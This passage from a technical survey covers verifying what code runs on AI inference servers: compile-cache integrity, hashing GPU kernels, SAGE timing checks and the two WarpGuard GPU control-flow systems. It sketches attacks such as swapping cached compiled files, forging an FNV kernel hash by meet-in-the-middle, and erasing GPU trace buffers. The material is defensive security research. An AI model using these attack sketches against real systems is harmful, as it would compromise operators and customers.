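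IMA covers Python less fully than compiled programs. Spina and colleagues concede that it works best for compiled programs and files installed in advance, and that "dynamically loaded scripts and runtime-generated code may not be captured". They recommend adding behavioural monitoring, but say it will miss an attacker who keeps within the normal pattern. For example, a malicious module could change "block" to "allow" without starting a process or opening a connection, and stolen data could leave in the text that the server routinely sends to customers. The GPU provides even less usable evidence, since vendors' behavioural data is not yet standardised, according to the draft.

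### Giving Python less to run

Another approach is to limit what can enter the program, so that there is less to record. In *Trusted Yet Flexible*, Steiakakis and Vasiliadis (2026) built a Python model server that runs entirely inside an SGX enclave and accepts models from untrusted third parties. It rejects pickles and takes only ONNX files, which contain a model's weights and a graph of standard operations. ONNX Runtime carries out these operations. The model's author can choose which operations to use but cannot add Python code. The server also checks each file's hash before loading it.

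The design added a moderate overhead of about 17% for small models compared with running outside the enclave. For larger workloads the overhead rose to 97%, though a comparison system written in Rust, a lower-level language, had an overhead of 265%. Using ONNX Runtime without PyTorch also kept the enclave image to 250–300 megabytes, while importing PyTorch pushed it past 800.

Attestation benefits because uploading a new model no longer adds code. The server can list each model's hash as data, and the approved program stays the same. However, the enclave still contains a full Python interpreter, which an attacker who found a flaw in the server or in ONNX Runtime might be able to use. A valid ONNX file can also contain a bad model, so a customer would still need to know which file produced the answer.

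SGX is poorly suited to large language models because it runs on the CPU and slows down sharply when a program outgrows its protected memory, typically around 128 megabytes. But an operator could apply the same restrictions to a confidential virtual machine with a GPU by using a read-only image and a patched interpreter with both securebits on, banning pickles, and leaving CPython's JIT off. The Linux kernel documentation describes IPE as best suited to fixed-function devices, whose owners install all the software in advance. A machine that serves one model all day comes close to that, but on a research cluster, where people run new code every hour, a list of approved scripts would be out of date almost immediately.

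Even the fixed server would need an exception for torch.compile, unless its image included a cache of every compiled graph and GPU kernel it would ever use.

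## Can compiled graphs and GPU kernels be checked against an approved list?

A compiled GPU kernel is a fixed string of bytes, so a server could hash it before sending it to the GPU. A verifier could then look up the hash in a list of approved ones, as it does for files at boot. NVIDIA's WarpGuard keeps such a list, but Lindenmeier and colleagues excluded code that a program generates while it runs. Writing the list for a model server is the hard part, because one model can compile to different machine code depending on the batch size, the GPU, the software versions and even small variations in timing.

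### From Python to machine code

vLLM's *torch.compile integration* follows a Llama model with one billion parameters through the compiler. The front end, Dynamo, starts from the function that computes the forward pass and traces it along with the functions it calls, which are spread over 13 source files. It saves the resulting graph as a readable Python file. The graph's inputs are the token numbers, their positions and the weights, and only the number of tokens changes from one turn to the next.

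vLLM wraps attention, the operation that lets a token draw on earlier ones, as a single step that Dynamo doesn't look inside, and cuts the graph at each of these steps. The model has 16 layers, which leaves 17 pieces to compile. Fifteen of them are identical, so the compiler has only three distinct pieces to deal with: one before the first attention step, one after the last, and the one that repeats in between.

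The back end, Inductor, turns each distinct piece into kernels. For example, Llama's code applies the SiLU function to one array and multiplies the result by another. These are two operations in the captured graph, but Inductor typically fuses them into one kernel so that the GPU need not store the intermediate result. It writes the kernel in Triton, a Python-like language for GPU programs. Triton translates the kernel to PTX, which NVIDIA's assembler turns into SASS and stores in a binary file called a cubin.

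A server could take a hash at any of these stages:

| Stage | What a matching hash shows | What could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Python source | The server had the approved model code | Everything the compiler did with it |
| Captured graph | The model consists of the approved operations, connected in the approved way | How the compiler fused them, and the order of the arithmetic |
| Triton code and settings | Each generated kernel follows the approved algorithm | Later optimisations |
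| PTX | The intermediate code is the approved version | The machine code, if the assembler or driver differs |
| SASS | The GPU received exactly the approved instructions | Launch settings, arguments, weights and other data |

Hashes from the early stages are easier to interpret and change less often, but the verifier has to trust every later translation. Santos-Grueiro's WarpGuard, a 2026 control-flow integrity system for GPUs that is unrelated to NVIDIA's, works on SASS because the compiler may remove a function call or move its return address from a register into memory, and neither change is visible in the source code or PTX. A record containing both the graph's hash and the SASS hashes would let a reviewer read what the model is meant to compute and identify the code that the GPU received.

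Some kernels skip most of these stages. Govedič and colleagues explain that torch.compile can choose between Triton and NVIDIA's cuBLAS and CUTLASS libraries for a matrix multiplication. The cuBLAS kernels come precompiled in a library file, so a measurement of the server's image already covers them. Libraries can also contain PTX, which the driver compiles if it finds no SASS for the machine's GPU. vLLM's captured graph stops before the output layer and the sampler, so a list of compiled pieces does not cover how the server picks the next token.

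Other compilers work similarly. JAX, Google's numerical library for Python, traces a function into a graph language called HLO, and the XLA compiler turns the HLO into a GPU program. In AWS's version of vLLM for its Trainium chips, torch.compile captures the graph, XLA converts it to HLO, and AWS's own compiler produces a binary for each combination of batch size and sequence length.

TensorRT, NVIDIA's compiler for trained models, produces a single file called an engine, which contains the chosen kernels and usually the weights. Hashing one file is simpler than hashing a directory of kernels. But a related product, TensorRT-RTX, compiles kernels during inference and, according to PyTorch's *Engine Caching*, saves them for later runs. A verifier would therefore have to accept new kernels after the server had started answering requests.

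### Why one model has many binaries

A captured graph is valid only under certain assumptions, such as the size and data type of an input. torch.compile generates checks called guards, which test these assumptions before each reuse. If a guard fails, torch.compile recompiles the code. An ordinary PyTorch program can therefore produce new kernels hours into a run, when an unusual input arrives.

vLLM avoids this by compiling a general version for any number of tokens before it takes requests. AMD's *ATOM compilation & CUDA graphs guide* describes a similar server that stops evaluating the guards after the first compilation. This keeps the list short, but the server then depends on its developers having got the assumptions right.

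An operator can also have vLLM compile extra versions for particular batch sizes, and the compiler then times several candidate kernels for each operation. This tuning is slow, so vLLM leaves it off by default. In vLLM's example, which multiplies an 8 × 2048 matrix by a 2048 × 3072 matrix, the fastest kernel took 0.0130 milliseconds and the runner-up, which works on tiles twice as wide, took 0.0134. With a gap this small, the compiler could easily pick the other kernel on a busy machine. According to NVIDIA's *Precision Control*, system noise sometimes decides between TensorRT kernels with similar timings, so repeated builds of the same model do not usually produce engines with bit-identical results.

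Each generation of NVIDIA GPU also has its own SASS, and a new compiler release can generate different code from the same graph. *How To Bring Compile Time Down to Zero*, a post on PyTorch's developer forum, lists the compiler's source code, the GPU's capabilities and Triton's source among the things that must match before PyTorch reuses a compiled result from its cache.

Suppose a company serves this Llama model on four types of GPU and supports six software releases. It compiles each of the three distinct pieces five times, once for any batch size and once each for batches of 1, 2, 4 and 8 tokens. That makes 15 entries for each combination of GPU and release, so the full list has 15 × 4 × 6 = 360 entries.

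Tuning makes the list longer. The repeated middle piece contains four matrix multiplications, the first piece one and the last piece three. If tuning could realistically choose either of two kernels for each multiplication, the three pieces have 2^4 + 2^1 + 2^3 = 26 possible versions at each of the four fixed sizes. Adding the three general versions gives 4 × 26 + 3 = 107 entries per combination, or 2,568 in all. A program could easily generate and search this list, but someone would still have to decide whether to approve each entry.

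Hashing the whole cache directory would be a mistake. The multiplications come in four shapes, so at four batch sizes the tuner makes 16 two-way choices, assuming it reuses its result for a shape it has already timed. These choices can produce 2^16 = 65,536 directories for a single GPU and software release. A list of individual kernels needs only 16 extra entries to cover the same choices.

### Code that enters through the cache

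When vLLM finds a cache that matches its configuration, it skips compilation and loads the stored files. vLLM's *Security* warns that these files are loaded without a cryptographic integrity check and that some of the file formats can run arbitrary code. An attacker who can write to the cache directory could replace a file and wait for the server to restart. If the cache lies outside the measured image, the launch measurement will still be correct, even though the attacker's code can run on the CPU as well as the GPU.

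The key under which a compiler stores a result is usually a hash, but it does not protect the result from tampering. According to JAX's *Persistent compilation cache*, the key covers the HLO before optimisation, the library version, the compiler flags and the name of the GPU. The key is computed from these inputs, not from the compiled binary, so an attacker can replace the binary without changing the key.

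Machines can also share compilation caches. PyTorch stores its compiled files in the system's temporary directory by default, but its *Compile Time Caching Configuration* describes an option to share them across a cluster through a Redis database. For SGLang, another program for serving language models, *Enabling cache for torch.compile* suggests generating the cache once and copying it to every machine. When a JAX job runs on many machines, one process writes the shared cache and all processes read it, so a single compromised machine could supply code to the rest. JAX's documentation warns that sharing a cache amounts to letting anyone who can write to it run code on your machine.

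NVIDIA's driver also caches the PTX it has compiled. In *Persisting CUDA cache between boots*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one participant found 268 megabytes of these files in an ordinary folder in their user profile. An operator who protects only PyTorch's cache leaves this one open to attack.

TensorRT engines carry the same risk. Some contain a copy of the TensorRT runtime so that they work with other TensorRT versions. According to NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility*, a program must set a flag declaring such an engine trusted before loading it. The flag only records the programmer's decision and does not check where the file came from.

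A server should also verify a file's hash before parsing its contents. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a bug in PyTorch's restricted mode for loading model weights, which is meant to stop a file from running code. A malicious file could corrupt memory during loading and potentially run code anyway. The bug affected saved models, but a parser for compile caches could have a similar flaw.

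The simplest defence is to put the cache in the measured, read-only image. An operator can instead turn off all of PyTorch's compile caches and recompile at every start. In vLLM's logs for the small Llama model, capturing the graph took 15 seconds and compiling the pieces took at least another eight. A larger model would take longer, and the delay matters to an operator who starts extra servers whenever traffic rises.

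### Compiling everything in advance

If the image contains every kernel the server will need, the operator can forbid further compilation. AWS's Trainium version of vLLM has a setting for this, which makes a missing cache entry a fatal error. The verifier then needs only the image's launch measurement and evidence that the setting was on.

On an NVIDIA GPU, the operator has to prevent runtime compilation in more than one place. With torch.compile turned off, vLLM's handwritten Triton kernels still compile when the server first calls them. The operator also has to turn off the driver's compiler, or it will translate any PTX for which it has no SASS. The image must then be rebuilt for each new GPU type or software release. This is probably the best option for a service that runs a few models on identical machines, since it reduces the problem to ordinary launch-time attestation.

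### Attesting the compiler

Where compiled code changes too often to keep an approved list of binaries, a build machine could attest to how it built each one. It would run an approved compiler in a TEE and sign a statement containing the hashes of the compiler, the input graph, the compiler options and the resulting binary. The serving machine would load only binaries with such a statement. The verifier would need to approve compilers and graphs, but not thousands of binaries.

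NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works* advises companies that serve several customers to build engines on a trusted host and send them over a signed, integrity-checked channel. The signature shows who built the engine, and attestation would add evidence of which compiler they used. The build host also needs the same type of GPU that will run the engine, because tuning has to time the kernels on that hardware. JAX can compile on one machine for a whole cluster, but only if that machine has the same GPU model and number of GPUs as each machine in the cluster.

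A serving machine can also compile its own kernels inside a confidential virtual machine. Gu and colleagues note that the virtual machine holds all sensitive code before sending it to the GPU. If the measured image contains the compiler and the model's source, and nothing else can supply code, the verifier can infer that the kernels came from an approved compiler without seeing their hashes. This inference fails if an attacker breaks into the virtual machine after launch. Signed statements from a separate build machine would still help in that case if the attacker could not reach the component that checks them.

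Either way, the verifier trusts the compiler to be correct. PyTorch, Triton and NVIDIA's assembler are large programs, and a kernel broken by a compiler bug would still pass attestation.

### Repeating the build

If the same source always compiled to the same binary, several organisations could build it independently and compare hashes, and nobody would have to trust a particular build machine. The main obstacle is that compilers may choose kernels by timing them, and the timings can vary between builds. NVIDIA's *Algorithm Selection and Reproducible Builds* describes a workaround in TensorRT, which can save its choices from one build in an editable cache and reuse them in the next. Build logs list the kernels available for each layer and the one chosen.

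The verifier then has to approve the saved decisions, because anyone who edits them can change which kernels go into the engine. Builders also need the same compiler version and options. Even then, small details can prevent a match. For example, when a JAX function calls back into Python, its HLO contains a memory address that changes from run to run, although the computation is the same.

Reproducible builds would be most useful to a regulator, who may not trust evidence from the operator's build machine. Trail of Bits found that outsiders could not check WhatsApp's image by rebuilding it.

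### Accepting any kernel that passes a check

All of these approaches identify particular binaries. *Honeycomb* (Mai, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) instead accepts any GPU kernel it can prove to be well behaved. Its validator reads the kernel's machine code when the program loads, so the compiler need not be trusted. The validator checks that the kernel never uses a register before setting it, jumps only to valid points in its own code, and stays within the memory regions assigned to it.

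One example is a kernel that fills an array. It launches at most 128 blocks of 256 threads, and each thread writes one four-byte value, so it can write at most 128 × 256 × 4 = 131,072 bytes. If the array starts at least that far below the end of the permitted region, every write is safe. The validator works this out once from the machine code. A trusted module then checks the starting address each time the program launches the kernel, and blocks the launch if the address is too high.

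This works well for neural networks because most of their kernels step through memory in regular patterns. Mai and colleagues tested 149 kernels on an AMD graphics card. The kernels of two models, ResNet18 and BERT, passed unchanged. A program for training a small GPT model needed 44 added checks because some of its kernels sort data and use one array to look up positions in another. Validating all of that program's kernels took 162 milliseconds, after which the program ran at full speed. BERT ran 2% slower. Launching an empty kernel took 25 microseconds instead of 13, which could slow a server that launches many short kernels.

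The validator also rejects some harmless code. In one benchmark, the compiler turned the expression -1-x into a single instruction that the validator could not interpret, and the researchers had to rewrite the source to avoid that instruction. A version for NVIDIA GPUs would be harder to build because NVIDIA does not publish a full specification of SASS.

More importantly, Honeycomb proves that a kernel stays within bounds but not that it computes the right thing, so the altered kernel that adds where it should multiply would pass. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Volta, a tool that proves two kernels compute the same function. It handles matrix multiplications, convolutions and several kinds of attention, whether a person, a compiler or a language model optimised the kernel. A verifier could approve one simple reference kernel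 and accept any faster version that Volta proved equivalent, which would remove most of the entries in the Llama example. Someone still has to write the reference, though AI agents helped build those for *Racer* (2026), which uses equivalence checking to look for bugs in GPU kernels.

These proofs could run on the verifier's side before deployment, so a serving machine would not need a complicated theorem prover. A research cluster that generates new kernels every day would benefit most. For a server with a fixed set of kernels, a list of hashes is simpler and gives a stronger guarantee about what the server loaded.

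### Recording the order of launches

Checking each kernel against an approved list does not show that the server ran all the required kernels, or ran them in the right order. Suppose a layer normalises its input, multiplies it by the weights and applies SiLU. Swapping the first two steps would change the output, but every kernel would still be on the list.

A hash chain like C-FLAT's solves this. The server starts with the verifier's nonce, h₀ = H(nonce). At each launch it computes

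hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, kᵢ, cᵢ),

where kᵢ is the kernel's hash and cᵢ is its launch settings. A missing, repeated or swapped kernel changes the final value.

CUDA graphs would reduce this overhead, because the server could hash each recorded graph at start-up and afterwards log only which one it replayed. vLLM needs a separate recording for each batch size, because a CUDA graph works only for the batch size it was captured at. By default, vLLM records the pieces between attention steps and launches attention separately. For the small Llama model, a turn consists of 17 recorded pieces and 16 attention steps, so the chain needs 33 entries plus those for the output layer and the sampler.

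Some CUDA graphs contain branches that can run at the same time, with no fixed order between them, so for these graphs the server would have to hash each launch together with the hashes of the launches it depends on. A recorded graph also contains the memory addresses of its inputs, which may change whenever the server restarts. Replacing each address with a label such as "weights of layer 3" would keep the hash stable, provided that a trusted component assigned the labels.

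Park and Lin (2023) showed that a TEE can enforce a recorded sequence of GPU commands as well as report it. In their system, GR-T, a cloud server without a GPU runs the GPU software, sends each command to a TEE-protected GPU on a customer's device, and records the exchange. The TEE can then replay the recording without the server. A verifier could approve such a recording once, but a language-model server would need many recordings because its batches keep changing.

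### What the list leaves out

A record of kernels, like a record of control flow, does not identify the weights, so they must be measured separately. TensorRT 10.14 and later can store engines without weights, and PyTorch recommends this for companies that serve several fine-tuned versions of one model, since the versions can share one engine. vLLM's server has an `/update_weights` endpoint that replaces the weights while the server is running and does not require the API key, so measuring the weights only at launch is not enough.

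The record also leaves out the arguments that the CPU passes to each kernel. For a matrix-multiplication kernel, these include the addresses of the two matrices. An attacker who changed one address could make layer 3 use the weights of layer 4, even though the approved kernel still ran in the approved place. Honeycomb's launch checks would allow this as long as both addresses were in the permitted region. A stricter policy could specify which buffer each launch must use, but it would not detect a change to the buffer's contents, such as an edited prompt or a flipped bit in a weight.

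A hash taken before launch cannot reveal a later hijack or a change to loaded code like the one in *GPUBreach*. Detecting a hijack requires evidence from the kernel as it runs.

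## Can execution inside a GPU kernel be recorded and checked?

Before 2026, the closest thing to attesting a running kernel was checking it up to the moment it started. *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) showed how a verifier can tell that an NVIDIA A100 is about to run an unmodified kernel, even when an attacker has administrator rights on the host. Because the A100 predates NVIDIA's confidential mode, SAGE relies on timing instead of a secret key in the chip.

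The verifier runs in an SGX enclave on the same machine as the GPU. It copies a small program to the GPU and sends it a random challenge. The program computes a checksum of its own code, reading memory in an order that depends on the challenge, and the verifier times the answer. An attacker who has altered the program can still produce the right checksum, but only by testing every read and substituting the original bytes for any that were altered. The program already keeps all 108 of the A100's streaming multiprocessors (the units that execute warps) busy and fills every register, so this extra work makes the answer late. If the checksum is correct and on time, the verifier and the GPU agree on an encryption key. The program then checks the customer's kernel against a hash and launches it directly, so the kernel can't be swapped between the check and the launch.

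Ivanov and colleagues tested how small a change to a program they could detect from its running time. The unmodified program took 494.1 milliseconds on average, and they set the detection threshold at 496.4. When they added a single no-op instruction to the program's loop, even the fastest run took 496.6 milliseconds. The unmodified program would exceed the threshold in about 0.5% of runs, in which case the verifier starts again.

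That test left out one of SAGE's defences. An attacker could run an altered program while pointing the checksum at a clean copy elsewhere in memory. To prevent this, the program can rewrite one of its own instructions on every pass, which ties the checksum to the code that is actually running. But a GPU caches recent instructions and keeps running the old one unless the loop is large enough to push it out of the cache. The larger loop used only 75% of the GPU's capacity, compared with 99% before, and an attacker could hide extra instructions in the idle time. Adding an inner loop brought the GPU back to full use, but the verifier's CPU then took 8 to 39 minutes to compute the expected checksum.

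How far the driver must be trusted is also unsettled. An earlier version of *SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2022) required trusting the GPU driver and runtime. The 2023 version no longer lists either as trusted, but it still relies on CUDA to prevent the host's software from accessing memory that GPU code allocates for itself.

SAGE stops checking once the kernel is running, so an unmodified kernel can still overflow an array and return to the wrong address. It also suits one long job better than a model server, because the customer must repeat the timed check before running another kernel later. Each check occupies the whole GPU for about half a second, and a language model needs dozens of kernel launches for each token.

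### One record per warp

NVIDIA's WarpGuard, which Lindenmeier and colleagues presented in July 2026, follows a kernel while it runs. It uses binary instrumentation, which adds instructions to a compiled program so that the program logs what it does. An earlier tool, *SASSI*, added these instructions with a modified copy of NVIDIA's assembler, so it worked only on code that passed through that assembler. WarpGuard uses the tool introduced in *NVBit* (2019), which can also instrument precompiled libraries. This matters for machine learning because NVIDIA supplies much of the fastest code in closed binaries such as TensorRT.

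NVBit rewrites a kernel's SASS when the kernel first loads. NVIDIA describes NVBit as a research prototype with no guarantee of support, and warns that every inserted call takes time because the GPU must save the program's state before the call and restore it afterwards.

WarpGuard inserts a call at the start of each basic block, a run of instructions that a program normally enters at the top and leaves at the bottom. The 32 threads of a warp would usually write identical records, so only the lowest-numbered active thread writes one for the whole warp.

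Each record takes 16 bytes. Four bytes identify the function and four give the block's position within it. Two identify the streaming multiprocessor and two identify the warp. The last four hold the active mask, which uses one bit per thread to show which threads were running.

The mask is needed when threads take different branches. Suppose a kernel launches more threads than an array has entries, so that in the last warp threads 0–19 have a value to process and threads 20–31 do not. The GPU runs the two groups one after the other, then runs them together again. The warp writes four records:

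| Block | Threads running | Active mask (hexadecimal) |
|---|---|---|
| A: compare position with array length | 0–31 | FFFFFFFF |
| B: process the value | 0–19 | 000FFFFF |
| C: write a zero | 20–31 | FFF00000 |
| D: finish | 0–31 | FFFFFFFF |

These records take 64 bytes. Each thread passes through three blocks, so logging the threads separately would take 96 records, or 1,536 bytes. If all the threads in a warp process a value, three records would replace the 96.

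The verifier holds a control-flow graph of the kernel, which lists its blocks and the permitted jumps between them. It checks that each recorded block is in the graph and that a permitted jump leads to it from the previous block. It uses the masks to identify different groups of threads and checks each group separately. Comparing neighbouring records without the masks would raise a false alarm here, because B and C belong to different groups and no jump leads from B to C. Checking each group separately also prevents an attacker from hiding one hijacked thread among the 31 others in its warp.

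These checks have some gaps. When the groups rejoin, the verifier skips the second check, since some groups may have no direct jump to the block where they meet. An attacker who diverted a warp at that moment would seem to face only the first check. The verifier also lets a function return to any of the places that call it, so a hijacked return to the wrong caller would pass. An indirect branch is one whose destination the program works out as it runs. The verifier accepts any destination for such a branch and reports the branch at the end. Lindenmeier and colleagues met no indirect branches in their tests.

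Checking one jump at a time also misses errors in the path as a whole. If a kernel should add up 128 partial products and corrupted data makes it leave the loop after 64, every jump is permitted but the answer is wrong. The records would contain the shorter path, but a verifier would need the correct number of repetitions to detect the error.

### Joining the CPU and GPU records

A kernel can follow a permitted path even though the CPU should never have launched it. WarpGuard deals with this by joining the CPU program's control-flow graph to those of its kernels.

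The operator builds the joint graph in advance from a trusted copy of the software. Each place where the CPU program launches a kernel gets a launch policy, which lists the permitted kernel hashes, the number of thread blocks and the number of threads per block. In the robot program described earlier, the policy for the instruction that starts the obstacle detector would permit only the detector's kernel, even though the program also contains kernels for other tasks.

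When the robot starts, the operating system hashes the CPU program. The verifier uses the hash to select the right graph and sends a nonce for the session. DynamoRIO, which instruments CPU programs much as NVBit instruments kernels, then logs the blocks each CPU thread enters and the address of each instruction that launches a kernel.

WarpGuard's prover intercepts each kernel launch before it reaches the GPU and sends the verifier a counter, the kernel's hash, the launch settings, and the CPU thread and address from which the launch came. The GPU records that follow carry the same counter, so the verifier can match them to the launch.

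The launch record would let a verifier distinguish three of the attacks. An unknown hash means somebody altered the kernel. A known hash at the wrong launch site means somebody substituted one approved kernel for another, and the wrong number of blocks or threads means somebody changed the launch settings.

Policies of this kind suit a robot that processes one camera image at a time. In a language-model server, the number of tokens changes from turn to turn, and the number of thread blocks often changes with it. The policy would need a rule, such as one block for every 128 tokens, instead of a fixed list, and the verifier would need trustworthy evidence of the token count.

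### What the kernel hash leaves out

WarpGuard relies on a hash to detect altered kernels. As Lindenmeier and colleagues define it, the hash covers only each instruction's offset (its position in the code) and opcode (the part that specifies the operation), although they also write that it "covers all instruction bytes".

An instruction contains more than its opcode and offset. Ivanov and colleagues decoded the instruction format of the A100, which belongs to the same Ampere generation as the Jetson GPU in the WarpGuard tests. Each instruction takes 128 bits, with separate fields for the opcode, the registers, any constant, and scheduling information. For example, `IADD3 R4, R4, 0x1, RZ` adds 1 to register R4. If an attacker changed the constant to 10, the opcode and offset would stay the same, so the hash as defined would not change. The kernel would also follow the same path, so the block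 records would not reveal the change either.

The hash would catch the altered kernel discussed earlier, which replaces a multiplication with an addition, because the two operations have different opcodes. It would miss a change that made the multiplication read a different register.

The hash function is also a poor choice for security. WarpGuard uses the 64-bit version of FNV-1a, which starts from a fixed number *h* and processes each byte *b* as follows:

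h ← (h ⊕ b) × p mod 2⁶⁴

Here ⊕ is exclusive-or, which flips the bits of *h* wherever *b* has a 1, and *p* is a fixed prime number. *The FNV Non-Cryptographic Hash Algorithm* (Noll, Vo and colleagues, 2026) advises against using FNV wherever it must be infeasible to find a second input with the same hash. An attacker who alters a kernel needs to find such an input.

Because *p* in the formula is odd, anyone can undo the multiplication and run the function backwards. An attacker could prepare 2³² variants of the first half of a malicious kernel and run the function forwards on each, then prepare 2³² variants of the second half and run it backwards from the approved hash. There are 2⁶⁴ pairs of halves and 2⁶⁴ possible values in the middle, so the attacker can expect about one pair to match there. Each list has about 4.3 billion entries, which a single large server could handle. The attacker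 would need enough harmless instructions to vary, but a long kernel has plenty of room for them.

Both faults look easy to repair. The prover could hash every byte of the kernel with a cryptographic function such as SHA-256, and NVIDIA's *Releases* lists a function in NVBit 1.8 that returns the bytes of each instruction. Some call instructions contain absolute memory addresses, which can change between runs, so the prover would first have to replace those addresses with stable labels.

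### Measured cost

Lindenmeier and colleagues tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, which has an eight-core Arm CPU and 8 gigabytes of memory that the CPU and GPU share. They logged either every basic block or only the first block of each function, and measured how many times slower each program ran:

| Workload | Every block | Functions only |
|---|---|---|
| SPECaccel, average | 39.3 | 26.7 |
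| ilbdc (SPECaccel) | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| md (SPECaccel) | 9.3 | 1.3 |
| spF (SPECaccel) | 128 | 75 |
| Eight TensorRT models, range | 15.5–120 | 1.9–6.9 |

SPECaccel is a suite of scientific programs for server GPUs. Three of them needed more memory than the Jetson has, and the team ran the rest on the suite's small test inputs. These short runs make the average overhead higher than it would be for long jobs, because NVBit has to instrument each kernel once, however briefly it runs. The program spF normally finishes in 0.56 seconds, but instrumenting its kernels took 63.7 seconds. For ilbdc, which launches the same kernel 1,000 times and normally runs for 17.8 seconds, instrumentation took 0.7 seconds. This start-up delay would be negligible for a model server that runs for weeks.

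Much of the remaining slowdown also came from the tools. When the team replaced WarpGuard's logging with inserted calls that did nothing, the SPECaccel programs ran almost as slowly as before. In small purpose-built tests, DynamoRIO and NVBit each made programs up to about five times slower on their own. A tracer built into the GPU could therefore be much faster, although two of the neural networks had a different limit.

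The eight networks classify images, detect objects, estimate poses, sharpen images or label regions of an image. With every block logged, ResNet-50 processed 20.5 images per second and MobileNet 34.9, which might be enough for a slow robot. YOLOv3-Tiny, an object detector, processed about one image every four and a half seconds. It produced 1.2 million records per launch, and an image-sharpening network produced 3.2 million. The CPU could neither collect nor check the records from these two networks fast enough. The other six produced between 1,700 and 42,000 records per launch.

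Logging only functions raised ResNet-50 throughput to 82.1 images per second, but it records much less evidence. Compilers often merge small functions into the kernel that calls them. If a kernel contains no separate functions, this mode writes a single record per warp, which shows that the warp started but not which branches it took. An attacker could also jump past the first instruction of a function to avoid the inserted call. Lindenmeier and colleagues offer the mode because they assume a hijack will most likely show up at a function boundary.

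### What the prototype does not yet do

Much of the joint graph has been designed but not implemented. The prototype collects records from the CPU and sends them to the verifier, but the verifier does not check them. The verifier also does not enforce launch policies. It prints a list of observed launches, which a person has to compare with the policy. The team did not carry out the three launch attacks, and its argument that the system would detect them depends partly on the mistaken claim about instruction bytes.

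WarpGuard instruments only functions that the kernel could legitimately reach, and the kernel in the staged GPU hijack never called the function that the attack targets. The researchers therefore added a call to it that would never run, so that NVBit would instrument the function. A real attacker could target an uninstrumented function, and the detour might leave no record until the kernel returned to instrumented code.

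The verifier needs each kernel's control-flow graph in advance. WarpGuard therefore cannot cover a server that compiles its kernels with torch.compile at start-up, unless the operator compiles them beforehand and builds a graph for each one.

The hardest problem to fix is that the attested kernel can write to the buffer where the GPU stores the records. An attacker who hijacks the kernel could therefore erase the evidence before the CPU reads it. The attacker would first have to find the buffer, which can be anywhere in a large address space. A smaller buffer would give the attacker less time, because the GPU would have to send records more often. Lindenmeier and colleagues acknowledge that these protections offer only a probabilistic guarantee.

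An attacker with the access achieved in *GPUBreach* can read all of the GPU's memory, so they could search it for the buffer. If they couldn't find the buffer, block records would offer some protection against the *GPUBreach* attack on cuBLAS, which changed a branch after the library had loaded. The verifier would detect the change if the edited branch led to a forbidden block, but not if it led to the wrong one of two permitted blocks.

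### Blocking a bad jump

A system that stops a hijack immediately does not need to keep a record of it. Santos-Grueiro presented a control-flow integrity system for GPUs, the other WarpGuard, in June 2026. It inserts checks into SASS just before the instructions that attackers exploit. A month later, Lindenmeier and colleagues wrote that they knew of no such system for GPUs.

To check a return, the system records the correct return address when the kernel calls a function, then compares it with the actual address when the function ends. If they differ, the system halts the kernel. Because this check uses the call that actually took place, it would catch a return to the wrong caller, which the graph in NVIDIA's WarpGuard would miss.

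The recorded address also sits in GPU memory, where an attacker might overwrite it along with the real one. Santos-Grueiro showed that this attack works against a plain copy. The system therefore stores each address with a short code computed from a secret key, and an attacker without the key can't produce a valid code for a false address. This protection depends on the key staying secret, and Santos-Grueiro notes that current GPUs have no hardware-protected place for such software to keep it.

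For an indirect call or branch, the system works out the permitted destinations from the binary and rejects any other. Suppose a kernel chooses an activation function from a table containing SiLU and ReLU. If an attacker changed the entry to point at unrelated code, the kernel would halt, but swapping SiLU for ReLU would pass the check because both are permitted there.

Sometimes a jump's permitted destinations cannot be determined from the binary. NVIDIA's WarpGuard then accepts any destination, while Santos-Grueiro's system marks the instruction as unsupported and does not count it as protected. An operator can then refuse to run the program or accept a known risk. Santos-Grueiro's system also separately counts jumps that need no check, such as direct branches, which always lead to the same place unless someone alters the code.

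The system classified 51,621 control-flow instructions in 77 binary files and performed 52.2 million checks as programs ran. But only 1,503 of those instructions were returns or indirect jumps and calls, and 934 of the 1,343 returns came from a single NVIDIA library. Only 31 of the files contained protected instructions. The system found permitted destinations for 154 entries in its list of indirect transfers and marked 15 others as unsupported. It also left 94 alternative destinations open to the kind of swap in the activation example.

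Santos-Grueiro tested each attack on an RTX 4070 laptop GPU, first without protection, then with logging only, and finally with blocking turned on. The blocked attacks included one that hijacked a single thread within a warp and one adapted from the published attack that Lindenmeier and colleagues also used. Others corrupted tables of function addresses in public software, including two quantum-computer simulators. A search of third-party binaries found code that stores return addresses in writable memory, but no return shown to be hijackable without a bug planted for the test.

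The results for machine-learning kernels are more reassuring. Santos-Grueiro found no returns in 53 Triton-compiled binaries, so an attacker would have no return address to overwrite. The binaries did contain six indirect transfers with unknown destinations. If the kernels that torch.compile generates with Triton are similar, a server could run many of them with few or no checks of this kind. Handwritten kernels and library code would still need inspection.

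### The price of blocking

Santos-Grueiro's main version also uses NVBit, and programs that normally ran for at least 50 milliseconds took about nine to ten times as long. NVBit again caused most of the delay. Once its calls were in place, looking up the stored information, computing the secret code and halting on a mismatch each added less than 1.3%.

Two other versions write the checks directly into the binary instead of using NVBit. On two very short test kernels, the NVBit version took 99 times as long as the original, while the direct versions took 0.95 and 0.27 times as long. Santos-Grueiro interprets the last two figures only as evidence that NVBit's overhead was gone, not as speed-ups.

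The direct version built to block attacks covers much less code. It works on one generation of GPU, and each patch needs a reviewed plan tied to the kernel's exact bytes. In 59 binaries from public test suites and NVIDIA's samples, it found 374 instructions it could protect, all in 17 of the binaries. In three of those 17, with 31 protected instructions in total, the patched program gave the same output as the original. If a new compiler release changes the bytes, the system will not load the existing plans.

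The NVBit version can handle a kernel that a program has just generated, because it analyses SASS as the kernel loads and does not need a graph from an earlier run. An operator who compiles kernels during a run therefore has to choose between this version, which has broad coverage but takes nine or ten times the running time, and a fast version that does not recognise the new code.

### Evidence for an outside verifier

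Blocking protects the operator, but by itself it gives a remote customer nothing to check. In *On Bridging the Gap between Control Flow Integrity and Attestation Schemes* (2024), Ammar, Abdelraoof and Vlasceanu point out that just turning on a CPU's built-in protections produces no trustworthy evidence about the run. They propose combining enforcement with attestation.

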